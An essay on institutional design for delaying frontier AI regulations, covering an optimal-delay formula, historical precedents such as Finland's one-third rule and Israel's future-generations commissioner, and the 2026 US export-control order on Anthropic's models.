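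None of these figures measures danger. A model whose horizon grows 1.7 times in three months doesn't become 1.7 times as harmful. It may gain no ability that would help a terrorist, or a single update may enable it to find flaws in hospital software.

### A formula for the best delay

The formula in this section is the author's own. Suppose a draft rule contains mistakes with an expected cost of E if it takes effect today. Reviewers remove mistakes at a rate of k per month, quickly at first and then more slowly as the easy ones run out. After T months, mistakes with a cost of E × e^(−kT) remain. Meanwhile, each month without the rule costs h. The total cost is:

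**E × e^(−kT) + hT**

The total is lowest when one more day of review saves exactly as much as one more day without the rule costs. The best delay is then:

**T\* = ln(kE/h) / k**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If kE is no greater than h, review does more harm than good from the first day, so the best delay is zero.

If E = 100, k = 0.5 and h = 10, the first month of review removes mistakes worth 39, the second 24, the third 14 and the fourth 9. Each month of delay also loses protection worth 10, so most of the fourth month isn't worth having, and the best delay under the formula is about 3.2 months.

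This assumes that a month without the rule always costs the same. But more capable models may do more harm, so suppose that h doubles every four months, in step with the time horizon. The best delay becomes:

**T\* = ln(kE/h) / (k + 0.173)**

The extra 0.173 is ln 2 divided by 4. With the same numbers, the best delay falls to about 2.4 months. The table gives the total loss from delays of different lengths.

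| Delay | Mistakes left | Total cost if h stays at 10 | Total cost if h doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 month | 61 | 71 | 72 |
| 3 months | 22 | 52 | 62 |
| 6 months | 5 | 65 | 110 |
| 12 months | 0 | 120 | 404 |

A year's delay is worse than no review at all, even if h stays the same. If h doubles every four months, even a six-month delay is too long. A three-month delay, like the EU's standstill, would do well in both cases.

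The best delay depends little on the doubling time. It would be 2.7 months if the doubling time were seven months, and 2.3 months if the doubling time were 3.6 months. A legislature therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute between Naam and the benchmark forecasters before choosing between a delay of two months and one of three. The dispute matters much more for year-long delays, because fast-growing harm has longer to build up.

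These numbers are invented, and others would give different answers. Doubling E adds about 1.4 months to the best delay if h stays constant, while tripling h cuts it to one month. A minor correction to a reporting form might have an E of 5. Since kE would then be 2.5, the council should let it through immediately unless the harm from each month without the correction is below 2.5.

### How fast can reviewers work?

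Slower reviewers should get more time, but only up to a point. If h stays at 10, the best delay is 2.3 months for reviewers with k = 1 and 3.7 months for slower ones with k = 0.25. But at k = 0.1, the first month's review does slightly less good than harm, so the best delay drops to zero. A council with two part-time members and no access to the regulator's evidence should get more staff and better access, or no power to delay, rather than a year to make up for it.

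Nobody has measured k for an AI rule, but METR needs at least one or two weeks to run a time horizon evaluation on a single model. A council probably couldn't commission new tests of several models, read the results and suggest changes within 30 days, the time that reviewers get under the US executive order on testing new models. It could check the definitions in a draft much faster.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic suggest how long a deeper study needs. Infobae reports that METR changed its view several times in those weeks about what might slow AI progress over the next year, and still wasn't confident in its conclusion. So a council that had asked for an answer after a month might have got one that METR later abandoned. But the study began from scratch and covered a whole company's research. A standing council could keep up with the evidence between rules and start each review with much of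 the work already done.

Reviewers could also use AI, which might make k grow as the models do. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. This suggests that AI could help with some parts of a review but do poorly on others. An agent might quickly test thousands of ways to split a training run so that no part exceeds the threshold, because a program can check each answer. It would probably help less in deciding which risks a rule should cover. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

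### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, waiting causes harm at a steady rate until the rule begins, but some harm continues after that. A developer that publishes a model's weights in week six can't get them back when the rule starts in week twelve. If copies are already on thousands of computers, the harm from that one release may be far greater than six weeks' worth of h.

Even a small chance of disaster can also shorten the best delay or reduce it to zero. Suppose the rule would prevent a disaster that would cause a loss of 2,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each month. That adds 20 to h and cuts the best delay from 3.2 months to one month, while a 2% monthly chance cuts it to zero.

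People who follow AI closely disagree widely about how likely a disaster is within months. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of one within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow by next May an outlier, and finds that even most people in AI safety expect extreme risks to be years away. Two people could agree about how well a council reviews rules and still disagree about whether it should exist, because only one of them shares Christiano's view. But the risk of a disaster counts against a delay only to the extent that the delayed rule would reduce that risk. A reporting duty that companies can satisfy after a disaster would do little to prevent one, so the risk does little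 to justify skipping a review of that rule.

Some mistakes also appear only once a rule is in use. Reviewers might not foresee that companies would respond to a duty to report incidents by filing hundreds of trivial reports, leaving officials unable to find the serious ones. If such mistakes are worth 40 out of 100, reviewers can work only on the other 60. The best delay then falls to 2.2 months, or 1.6 if h doubles every four months. The regulator would do better to start the reporting duty early and promise to revise it after six months.

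A rule can also become outdated during the delay. A council might spend two months perfecting a definition of "training run" while developers adopt a new training method that the definition doesn't fit. The harm from mistakes in the rule could then start rising again, and a long delay would leave the rule worse than a short one.

### The value of waiting for news

So far reviewers have only looked for mistakes in the rule, but they might also learn something that changes whether the rule is worth having. For example, a test in the second month could show that the models the rule covers can't help anyone build a weapon.

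Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until such news arrives. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) study the decision to develop a natural area. A wilderness is hard to restore, so a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to approve development than the expected costs and benefits alone would suggest. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) make the related argument that a company that can't recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait for news about prices, even if the factory looks profitable today.

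Option value can favour either delay or speed. Suppose a testing rule would make companies spend 40 on laboratories they couldn't resell. The rule's benefit is 100 if today's models are dangerous and zero if they are harmless, and the two are equally likely. Adopting it now has an average net value of 50 − 40 = 10.

Now suppose a study will show in three months whether the models are dangerous, and the regulator can wait and adopt the rule only if they are. If waiting gives up 15 of the 100 in benefits, it is worth half of (85 − 40), or 22.5. That is better than adopting the rule now, because companies don't spend money on testing laboratories if the models turn out to be harmless. But if a developer plans to publish its model's weights next month, and waiting therefore gives up 60 of the 100, then waiting is worth half of (40 − 40), or nothing, and the regulator should act at once. Waiting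 and acting now are worth the same when waiting gives up 40 of the 100.

So the argument depends on which actions can't be undone. It favours delaying a rule that would make companies build things they can't resell, but moving quickly on one that would stop them from releasing things they can't recall, and many frontier AI rules would do both.

The right length for a delay also depends on whether the expected news will arrive. Even after its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the acceleration. A council that wants to wait for news should therefore have to name the study or test it expects and the date, because a council that can't do so probably has no specific evidence to wait for.

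### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

People cite this dilemma both for and against early regulation, and it can support either side of an argument about delay too. Supporters of delay can emphasise how little the regulator knows. In 2026 it may be guessing which abilities next year's models will have, and a rule aimed at the wrong one would waste money and attention. Critics can reply that people quickly come to depend on a model. If ten thousand companies build their software on it during a three-month delay, an official will be more reluctant to order its withdrawal afterwards.

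To choose between them, a council would have to compare how fast it is learning with how fast people are coming to depend on the model. The choice may differ between training rules and release rules. Delaying a reporting duty for large training runs might mean losing some information about a few runs, but it wouldn't make anyone depend on a new product. Delaying a release rule could let a company put a model into millions of phones.

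Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. For AI rules, this suggests a short delay and an easy way to amend the rule later. A government that expects never to revisit a rule has more reason to take a year over it, but a compute threshold will need changing soon anyway. If the regulator plans to revise it every six months, mistakes that reviewers miss will usually do damage for only six months. That lowers E and so shortens the best delay.

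### Longer delays for loosening rules

The delay can often be longer when a rule loosens a restriction, because the old protection stays in force in the meantime. In the formula, h becomes the cost of keeping the old restriction, such as unnecessary tests and products that reach customers late. The expected harm from mistakes may be higher, because if the regulator drops a testing requirement too soon, a developer could release a system it can't recall.

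If E = 200, h = 5 and k stays at 0.5, the best delay is 6.0 months, or 4.4 if h doubles every four months. These values are also invented, but the direction seems right for a rule that, for example, lets companies publish the weights of very capable models without testing them. A legislature could reasonably cap the council's delays at two or three months for tightening rules and six months for loosening them.

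Sometimes even three months would be too long to delay a loosening rule, because the old restriction might itself be dangerous. Suppose a release rule stops a company from giving hospitals a model that finds flaws in their software, while criminals already use a foreign model with the same ability. Each month of delay leaves hospitals open to attack, and h may be as high as it is for an urgent tightening rule.

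An outdated threshold can also do harm by covering too many models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may soon cover dozens, and officials who have to check harmless models have less time for dangerous ones. Raising the threshold could then improve safety, and delaying the change would prolong the backlog.

A long delay can be unusually hard on a developer too. If the old rule forbids the release of a finished model and the council keeps that rule in place for another six months, the best rival models at release will have horizons 2.8 times longer than when the model was new. The developer may never recover what it spent on training. Some people would welcome that as a way to slow the race, but it is doubtful that the race would slow if rival developers are in a country without such a rule.

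Rules that loosen some requirements and tighten others are harder still. If a regulator replaced a compute threshold with a test of what models can do, the new rule might free some large, apparently harmless models and cover some small, dangerous ones for the first time. A six-month delay would leave the small models uncovered for all that time, while a two-month delay would give the council less time to check that the large ones are harmless. If the regulator can't split the rule in two, the shorter limit is probably better, because the council can recommend stricter treatment of the large models later, but nobody can recall a small model once its weights are public.

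## Who should sit on the body, and who should be able to start a delay?

In the opening example, a council of scientists and retired judges held the power to delay. A legislature could instead give that power to a minority of its own members, to an independent commissioner or to citizens chosen by lot. The choice affects how well the holders can find mistakes in a compute threshold, who might pressure them, and whether the public will accept a delay from people it may never have voted for.

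### A third of the legislators

The most developed proposal for letting a minority of legislators start a delay comes from outside AI. In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) proposes that any third of a legislature could act if they believe a bill could seriously harm future generations. They could postpone the final vote until after the next election or demand a referendum, to be held at least a year later. A majority of the new parliament or of voters would then decide.

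The minority would first have to present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence of serious harm to need an answer. The burden of proof would then pass to those who reject the claim. Legislators who oppose the delay (Ekeli suggests 10% would be enough) could take the dispute to a constitutional court, which could refuse the delay if it found the minority's case unconvincing. A later version of the proposal, in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (Ekeli 2016), also lets the court refuse if it suspects the minority of using the power for tactical reasons.

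Ekeli starts from the principle that people seriously affected by a decision should have some say in it. Future people can't vote or lobby, so he wants present legislators to be able to act for them. He expects the threat of a delay to change bills before anyone uses one, as happens with presidential vetoes. An election would also give voters time to learn about the bill and to choose the people who decide on it.

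He borrows another argument from the political theorist Jon Elster, who wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A legislator who has to defend a position in public as good for posterity will drop the demands he can't defend that way, even if he doesn't care about posterity.

For frontier AI, the harm condition would mostly let a minority delay laws that loosen the rules. If a majority wanted to let companies publish the weights of very capable models without testing them, a minority could point out that nobody can recall the weights later. A minority would find it harder to argue that a stricter testing duty would seriously harm future people, though someone could say that it would hold back medical research. Ekeli recognises that both sides may claim to speak for posterity. His example is nuclear power, which a majority might want because it limits global warming and a minority might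 fear because of its risks. This doesn't trouble him, since a delay only prolongs the debate, but delaying an AI rule also keeps the old law in force for longer.

Ekeli takes the risk of tactical abuse seriously, but he replies that a cynical minority would struggle to make a convincing case, that voters would punish obvious abuse, and that even an insincere delay might lead to useful discussion. But few voters will follow a dispute about FLOP, so they are unlikely to punish anyone over it. The court is a better safeguard, but it would need a deadline. If the judges took two months to decide whether a three-month delay was justified, their answer would come too late to matter much.

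Another objection is that a minority should not be able to hold up what the majority wants. Ekeli answers that the majority still decides, and that its decision deserves more respect once the majority has carefully considered the people affected. This answer is persuasive for a delay of a few months, but less so for one that could outlast the government, which may then never get to take the final vote.

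The length of the delay is the main problem with using Ekeli's proposal for AI. If elections come every four years and bills pass at an even rate, the average delay would be two years. The time horizon of the best models would grow 64-fold in that time if it kept doubling every four months. Ekeli values the intervening election because it gives voters a say, but in the bargaining formula an election can also turn a delay into a veto.

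Ekeli's threshold of one-third would also work differently from country to country. In the US House of Representatives a third is 145 members, and the minority party has had more seats than that in every Congress since 1980. The opposition would therefore always be able to start a delay, whatever its views on the future. In Sweden, the 62 members who held up the data retention law would have fallen far short of the 117 his rule requires. Ekeli also worries that a short-sighted majority of more than two-thirds could leave too few members to start a delay.

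### Finland's one-third rule

Finland had a rule much like Ekeli's for most of the twentieth century, although neither of his articles mentions it. One-third of parliament (67 of its 200 members) could leave an ordinary bill "in abeyance" until after the next election. The new parliament could then pass it by a simple majority. The minority did not have to show that the bill would harm anyone, and no court examined its motives.

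A government therefore needed 134 seats, rather than 101, to be sure of passing its laws on time. With fewer, it had to bargain with the opposition or bring more parties into the coalition. Political scientists often cite the rule as one reason Finland had such broad coalitions. It can't be the only reason, because a five-party coalition with well over 134 seats took office in 1995, after the rule had ended.

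In 1987 Parliament shortened the delay, so that a minority could usually hold a bill only until the next annual session. In 1992 it abolished the delay for most ordinary laws. Reformers wanted majority governments to be able to carry out their programmes. Finland was also in a deep recession, and the government wanted to change taxes and spending quickly. A rule that had encouraged compromise in calmer years had become an obstacle when waiting became more harmful, as the formula for the best delay would predict.

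Until 1995, a third of the members of Finland's parliament could still delay a bill that reduced basic social security. An equivalent rule for AI would let a minority delay a law that loosened a protection but not one that tightened it. Finland's parliament evidently thought it possible to tell the two apart, at least for welfare payments.

### An independent commissioner

Israel gave a similar power to one expert. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations to advise it on bills in twelve areas, including science, technology, health and the environment. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee, was the only person to hold the post.

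According to the translation of the law in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), committee chairmen had to invite the Commissioner to debates on bills that he had marked as important for future generations. They also had to arrange the date with him and allow him "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare an evaluation. The law did not mention a power to delay, but this requirement gave him one, because the debate had to wait while he prepared.

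Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, explain that the Commissioner could decide how much time he needed. They consider this equivalent to a suspensive veto that gave him leverage over urgent bills affecting the budget. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, go further and call it an effective veto. But the clauses on his role in legislation gave him only time and a hearing, and a committee could ignore his advice after hearing it.

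He used the power rarely, and then behind the scenes. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him explaining that delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He had good reason for caution, because a simple majority of the Knesset could amend the law that created his office.

With at most four staff and a yearly budget of about €400,000, the office worked on 273 issues. It launched 166 legislative initiatives, 93 of them successful, according to Rose and Hoffmann. It spent much of its effort on protecting the coastline and reforming pensions. These totals don't show how many of the 93 successes depended on a threat of delay, and because the threats were private, no one is likely to find out.

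Shoham's term ended in 2006. The Knesset left the post vacant, contrary to its own law, and abolished it in 2010. Members complained about the cost and the Commissioner's power to interfere in their work. One objected that he had gone beyond presenting facts and begun to decide "what is good and what is bad".

A few years later, Hungary's parliament sharply reduced the powers of its own strong commissioner. Jones and colleagues conclude from the two cases that politicians tend to reject bodies given too much power too early. Wales has a weaker commissioner, who can't delay anything but can require public bodies to publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations. That office has lasted since 2016. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues credit it with a key part in stopping a £1.4 billion motorway extension in 2019.

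Two abolished or weakened offices are few to generalise from, and Hungary's change came while the country was rewriting its whole constitution. Israel's office caused so few delays that its case doesn't show that delays made it unpopular. Legislators may have disliked the mere possibility of delay. An open-ended right to "reasonable time" would worry them more than a right to ninety days, since nobody could say in advance how long a delay might last.

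It would help if the law set a maximum delay and required an AI council to use its delaying power openly. The law could also keep members in office until their successors arrive, so that the rule-maker couldn't disable the council by leaving seats empty. A council with several members would be less vulnerable than a single commissioner to a quarrel with one committee chairman. Averchenkova and colleagues recommend considering multi-member bodies for a similar reason.

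### Citizens chosen by lot

In Green House's *Guardians of the Future*, the British philosopher Rupert Read proposes a new part of the legislature whose members would be selected at random, like jurors, so politicians could not fill it with their friends. These Guardians could veto laws likely to substantially harm future people, review major administrative decisions, and initiate laws of their own.

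Jones and colleagues considered the idea for Britain but decided not to recommend it, because the bodies with vetoes they had studied did not last. Limiting the Guardians to a delay would remove much of that objection. A few dozen unelected people could no longer overrule a parliament, and a company would gain less by winning them over.

But the limit would also remove much of what Read wanted. If parliament votes to let companies release model weights without testing, a three-month delay only postpones the release. People born in 2060 are hardly better off unless parliament changes its mind in that time. A veto could protect them from an irreversible decision even if today's legislators were not persuaded.

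Guardians who could only delay would also have to learn fast. The Irish citizens' assembly that considered abortion met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, a period longer than a three-month delay. Compute thresholds are also less familiar to most people than abortion. A standing panel could avoid some of this time pressure if its members served for a year or two and a few of them were replaced every few months. They would then have studied training runs before the next rule arrived.

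The panel can't be very small either, because whether it delays a rule would then sometimes depend on who happened to be drawn. Suppose 40% of the public would support a certain delay if they studied the matter. A random panel of 25 people would have about a 15% chance of containing a majority for it, and a panel of 100 would have about a 2% chance.

Choosing members by lottery makes the panel difficult to pack, but outsiders could still influence it because the members would depend on whoever explained the subject to them. If company engineers gave most of the briefings, 100 independent people might reach the companies' conclusion in good faith. Someone would have to choose the advisers without a lottery, and that choice would matter as much as the choice of members.

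### Appointed members

Appointment can bring in people who understand the subject and don't need to win elections. The House of Lords includes doctors, scientists and former judges, as well as many retired politicians. Most members owe their seats to a prime minister, though, and peers may keep outside jobs if they declare them. The dispute over AI and copyright showed that peers are also reluctant to use all their power, because they know voters never chose them.

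The German political scientist Tine Stein has proposed something closer to the council in the opening example. Her "ecological council" would review bills for environmental harm and could delay them. As Ekeli describes it, the legislature would elect each member for a single nine-year term, so members would have no reason to seek anyone's favour. He likes the idea but points out that Stein doesn't fix the length of the delay. He also expects the parties to fill the council with their own supporters, and to try harder the longer it can delay a bill. If he is right, a council that could delay bills for only three months would attract less partisan interest than one that could delay them for a year, and would probably get better members.

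Staggered terms would help too. If a council has nine members and one seat falls vacant each year, a government that lasts four years fills only four seats, too few for a majority. A government that lasts eight years would fill eight, so the law could divide the appointments among the national academy of sciences, the senior judges and the legislature.

Reserving seats for organisations that work on AI safety would have the same problems that Ekeli finds in a proposal by the political theorist Andrew Dobson, who once suggested reserving seats in parliament for representatives elected by environmental groups. Ekeli objects that no single lobby has privileged knowledge of what future people need, and that the arrangement would settle in advance a question that people reasonably disagree about. A safety group may be right that a threshold should be lowered, but a council that began from that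 conclusion would find it hard to persuade anyone who doubted it.

The table compares the four kinds of holder. The judgements are rough, and each could change with the details of the design.

| Who holds the power | Knowledge of frontier AI | Independence from the rule-maker | Claim to delay an elected government's rule | Likeliest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the legislators | Low, apart from a few specialists | Good for the opposition, poor for the governing party | Strong, since voters elected them | Party tactics and campaign donations |
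| One expert commissioner | High in one or two fields | Weak if the legislature can abolish the post | Moderate | Pressure on one person |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Low at first | Strong | Moderate, if the panel is large | Whoever briefs them |
| An appointed council | High, if the law requires it | Depends on who appoints and for how long | Weak to moderate | Appointments and ties to industry |

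### Who should start a delay?

One group can decide that a rule needs examining and another can examine it. Legislators have the best claim to start a delay but little ability to find technical mistakes, which an expert council is better able to find. A law could keep Ekeli's trigger, letting a third of the legislators refer a new AI rule to an appointed council, but replace his two-year wait with a period of up to three months for the council to report.

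An opposition party might refer every rule it disliked, so referral alone should not secure the full three months. It could instead start a three-week hold, during which the council would look for a specific fault. To extend the hold, five of the nine members would have to name the fault, or the test result they were waiting for. A frivolous referral would then leave the public without the rule's protection for three weeks. The council also needs to be able to start a hold itself, since legislators may not notice a badly worded definition of "training run", but this could reasonably require three members rather than one.

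AI companies should not be able to start a delay. A developer has a reason to object to every new rule that would restrict it, and usually has the money to do so. Campaign groups that want stricter rules would also have a reason to object to every loosening. Both can send their evidence to the council, which might act on it if it is good.

### Experts with ties to AI companies

An appointed council needs people who understand how companies train frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies or used to. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs had gone into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Many of those who stayed at universities receive company grants or rely on computing power that companies donate. Independent testers also depend on the companies, because they can't study an unreleased model unless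 its developer gives them access.

A former employee can also have a large financial stake in the outcome. Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, so an engineer who left three years ago might still lose a lot of money if a strict rule delayed her old employer's next model. The Israeli law would not have excluded her on those grounds. It barred anyone who had been active in party politics in the previous two years, but had no qualification concerning business interests. Hungary's rules were better on this point because they excluded people whose other employment or business could create a conflict, according to Jones and colleagues.

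Members of public bodies often deal with a conflict of interest by stepping aside for one decision. That works when the decision concerns a single product, but a compute threshold affects every frontier developer. A member with shares in Anthropic would gain or lose even from a rule that bound only OpenAI, because the two companies compete. She would have to step aside so often that she could do little of the council's work.

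A stricter rule could exclude anyone who holds shares in an AI developer, receives research funding from one, or has worked for one in the past two years. It should also cover money from groups that campaign for particular AI rules. Their staff would not get rich from a stricter threshold, but they would find it awkward to vote against their employer's main demand.

Such a rule would exclude many good candidates, including the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano. Few people know more about AI safety than he does. He founded a nonprofit that studies it and led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

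The council could still hear from him. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, may invite specialists with conflicts of interest to share what they know at its meetings, but they don't take part in the final evaluation. An AI council could do the same, and publish what its witnesses told it unless there was a good reason for secrecy.

The shortage may also be less severe than it sounds. A council of nine might need only three or four machine-learning researchers if the other members knew about law, security or statistics and the council had capable staff. A country the size of the United States can surely find that many. A small country might have to recruit abroad, which Israel's law would have prevented because it required the Commissioner to be a citizen and resident.

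### Access to secret test results

Even the best experts can't find an error in evidence they haven't seen, such as the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 or the findings Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A regulator might lower a threshold because a secret test showed that smaller models could break into hospital networks. A council that saw only the new threshold would have to trust the regulator or delay the rule without knowing the reason for it.

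Israel's Commissioner could demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state-owned companies. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over any part that was safe to release. This compromise was sensible for pensions and coastlines, but for frontier AI it could let ministers withhold almost any finding about a dangerous capability, since nearly all such findings have some bearing on public safety.

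A better arrangement would give at least three members security clearance, so that they could read the evidence and tell the others whether it supported the rule. The three-month clock could start only once the regulator had handed over the evidence. The regulator would then have a reason to be quick, whereas in Israel the Commissioner controlled the timing.

The government decides who gets security clearance, so officials could keep a critic off the council by finding her a security risk, without explaining why in public. Britain has accepted similar government control over the parliamentary committee that oversees its intelligence agencies, whose members parliament appoints from the prime minister's nominees. An AI council would do better to let a judge review any refusal of clearance in private.

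A lottery is the selection method hardest to combine with secrecy. Vetting takes months, some people would fail it, and others would decline to answer questions about their debts and relationships. The remaining panel would no longer be a random sample of the public. Citizens chosen by lot could still judge the council's public reasons, but they probably couldn't judge the evidence behind a rule on AI-assisted hacking.

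### Countries without frontier developers

An international delaying body would have to decide which countries get seats. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a body limited to governments with frontier developers would be very small, and its two leading members would both have companies to protect. Kenya and Chile have no such companies, but an AI-assisted cyberattack could hit their banks as easily as American ones. Their officials would have fewer commercial reasons to delay a strict rule.

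Countries without a frontier developer would still have interests of their own when they vote. Such a country may want cheap access to the best models, and may see a release rule as a way for rich countries to keep those models to themselves. Some, such as Malaysia, which hosts large data centres, also earn money from the industry without training frontier models. But their interests would differ from those of the United States and China, which makes it more likely that someone would question a rule the two had agreed between themselves.

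Smaller countries are also easier to threaten, as the United States showed before the shipping vote in October 2025. A secret ballot would help. If a body of fifteen governments announced only that at least five had voted for a delay, and published their reasons in a joint text, nobody could be sure which governments to punish. But citizens couldn't hold their own governments to account for the vote, which may be acceptable for a sixty-day delay but would not be for a veto.

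Another way to protect members from threats is to seat individual scientists instead of governments. They might come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats.

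However, the panel's mandate does not fit a delaying power. The panel must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it covers only non-military uses. It could perhaps find that a threshold rests on bad evidence without being prescriptive, but it could not suspend that threshold for sixty days. A yearly report would also usually come too late to help with a delay of two or three months. Only the General Assembly could widen the mandate, and the rule-makers would still have to agree to be bound by it.

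Widening the panel's mandate could also damage it. Governments had some reason to accept independent scientists in 2026 because they could not block anything. If the panel could suspend a training limit, each government would care much more about how its members would vote, as Ekeli expects parties to do with members of Stein's council. It would be safer to leave the panel as it is and recruit for the delaying body from scientists who have finished their terms on the panel. The first of them should be available in early 2029.

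## Who should be able to override a delay, and what should happen in an emergency?

Even a delaying body that a legislature has chosen carefully will sometimes hold up a rule that should have taken effect at once. The legislature can let such a delay last its full length or give someone the power to end it early. It also has to decide what officials may do when a danger must be dealt with in less than three weeks.

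### The clock and the vote

The simplest way to end a delay is to let it run out. Nobody has to persuade or outvote anyone, and companies know the latest date the rule can start. The council should also be able to lift the delay early once the regulator has fixed the fault. The drawback is that if the council holds up a threshold for 90 days out of stubbornness, the regulator can only wait the full 90 days.

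A legislature could instead end the delay by passing its rule again by a simple majority. If it could do this at any time, the delay would achieve very little, because the same members could pass the rule again the next day. The vote makes more sense after a minimum wait of perhaps 30 days, once the council has published its objection. This kind of override also suits laws better than regulations. A single official who sets a compute threshold could reaffirm it with a signature, so the legislature would have to hold the vote, and it would seldom find time for a dispute about such a technical threshold.

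Requiring a larger majority to override a delay lets a smaller minority keep it in place. Sweden's five-sixths rule let 62 members keep a bill waiting, and a two-thirds rule would let just over a third of those voting do the same. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, warn that supermajority requirements can cause the same deadlocks as a veto. In Lebanon, where parliament elects the president by a two-thirds majority, the election stalled when the largest Christian party opposed a Christian candidate backed by Hezbollah. A failed vote to override a delay does less damage because the delay ends anyway.

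A more serious problem is timing. Two-thirds of a legislature will probably agree to end a delay after a disaster, when everyone can see why the rule was needed. They are much less likely to agree when a few experts are warning of a disaster that hasn't happened.

### An umpire for unjustified delays

An umpire could judge whether a particular delay is justified, which a time limit or a voting threshold cannot do. Levy and O'Flynn propose an umpire for countries where ethnic or national groups share power and each can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Their main example is Northern Ireland, where unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland.

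If 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly sign a "petition of concern" against a measure, it needs a majority overall and in each community (unionist and nationalist), or 60% overall with at least 40% in each. One community can therefore block something that most members want. The parties have tabled 159 of these petitions, including some on same-sex marriage and planning reform. Levy and O'Flynn doubt that all of them concerned a community's vital interests.

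In January 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort, to give written grounds, and to allow 14 days to consider each one. Nobody tabled a petition in the next two years. That is weak evidence that the reform worked, because the largest unionist party brought down the government in February 2022, which paralysed the Assembly without a petition. The reform also didn't settle what happens if the parties still disagree after the 14 days.

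That is where an umpire would come in. Levy and O'Flynn want it to apply a proportionality test, which courts in many countries use to decide whether a law restricts a right too much. They don't discuss AI or delays, but their four questions adapt to a council that holds up an AI rule:

1. Does the delay have a legitimate aim? Checking a doubtful definition is one, but giving a favoured developer time to release its model is not.
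2. Is the delay likely to achieve that aim? If the council is waiting for a study, the study should be due before the delay ends.
3. Could a milder step achieve it just as well, such as a shorter delay or a delay to one clause?
4. Is the likely benefit large enough to justify going without the rule for that long?

The third question would rule out some delays that look reasonable. For example, a council member might notice that a company could avoid a threshold by splitting its training into two runs. That mistake makes the rule too weak, not too strict. It justifies an amendment but not a delay, because the regulator could apply the threshold today and fix it next month, and the public would be safer in the meantime than under the old law.

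The fourth question is the hardest because the umpire has to weigh the danger of waiting against the harm a faulty rule would do, which is what the regulator and the council have just disagreed about. The umpire should probably overrule the council on this question only when waiting is obviously far more dangerous, for example when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights and the council is worried about paperwork.

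Levy and O'Flynn would accept a court as umpire but prefer a standing commission or a panel of citizens, because a politicised court does wider damage to the rule of law. For frontier AI, a small commission seems the most practical, because the umpire may have to read secret evidence and decide within a week. If it misses that deadline, the delay should end for a rule that tightens controls and continue for one that loosens them, so that the more protective law applies.

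The umpire should publish the reasons for its rulings. Levy and O'Flynn expect such rulings to gradually provide guidance on which vetoes will survive, though a council that delayed only two rules a year would produce precedents slowly. They also concede that creating an umpire doesn't by itself make anyone accept its decisions. In Bosnia, an international official with the power to impose binding decisions has faced persistent questions about who holds him to account. An umpire that could only shorten a temporary delay should be easier to accept because it would have much less power.

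### The export-control order of June 2026

Sometimes a government acts before anyone can delay it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. The two were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and had been on general release for three days, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic switched off both for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

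Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet its order also covered Canadians and Kenyans.

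Commerce also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The statute, as published by GovInfo, gives this kind of letter as an example of an interim control, but the statute refers to technology that officials have identified through a process with public comment. Officials could not have completed such a process for these models in three days, though Commerce might argue that it had already identified the technology in general.

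It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user receives answers but never the model's weights, and that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might use millions of answers to train a copy. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

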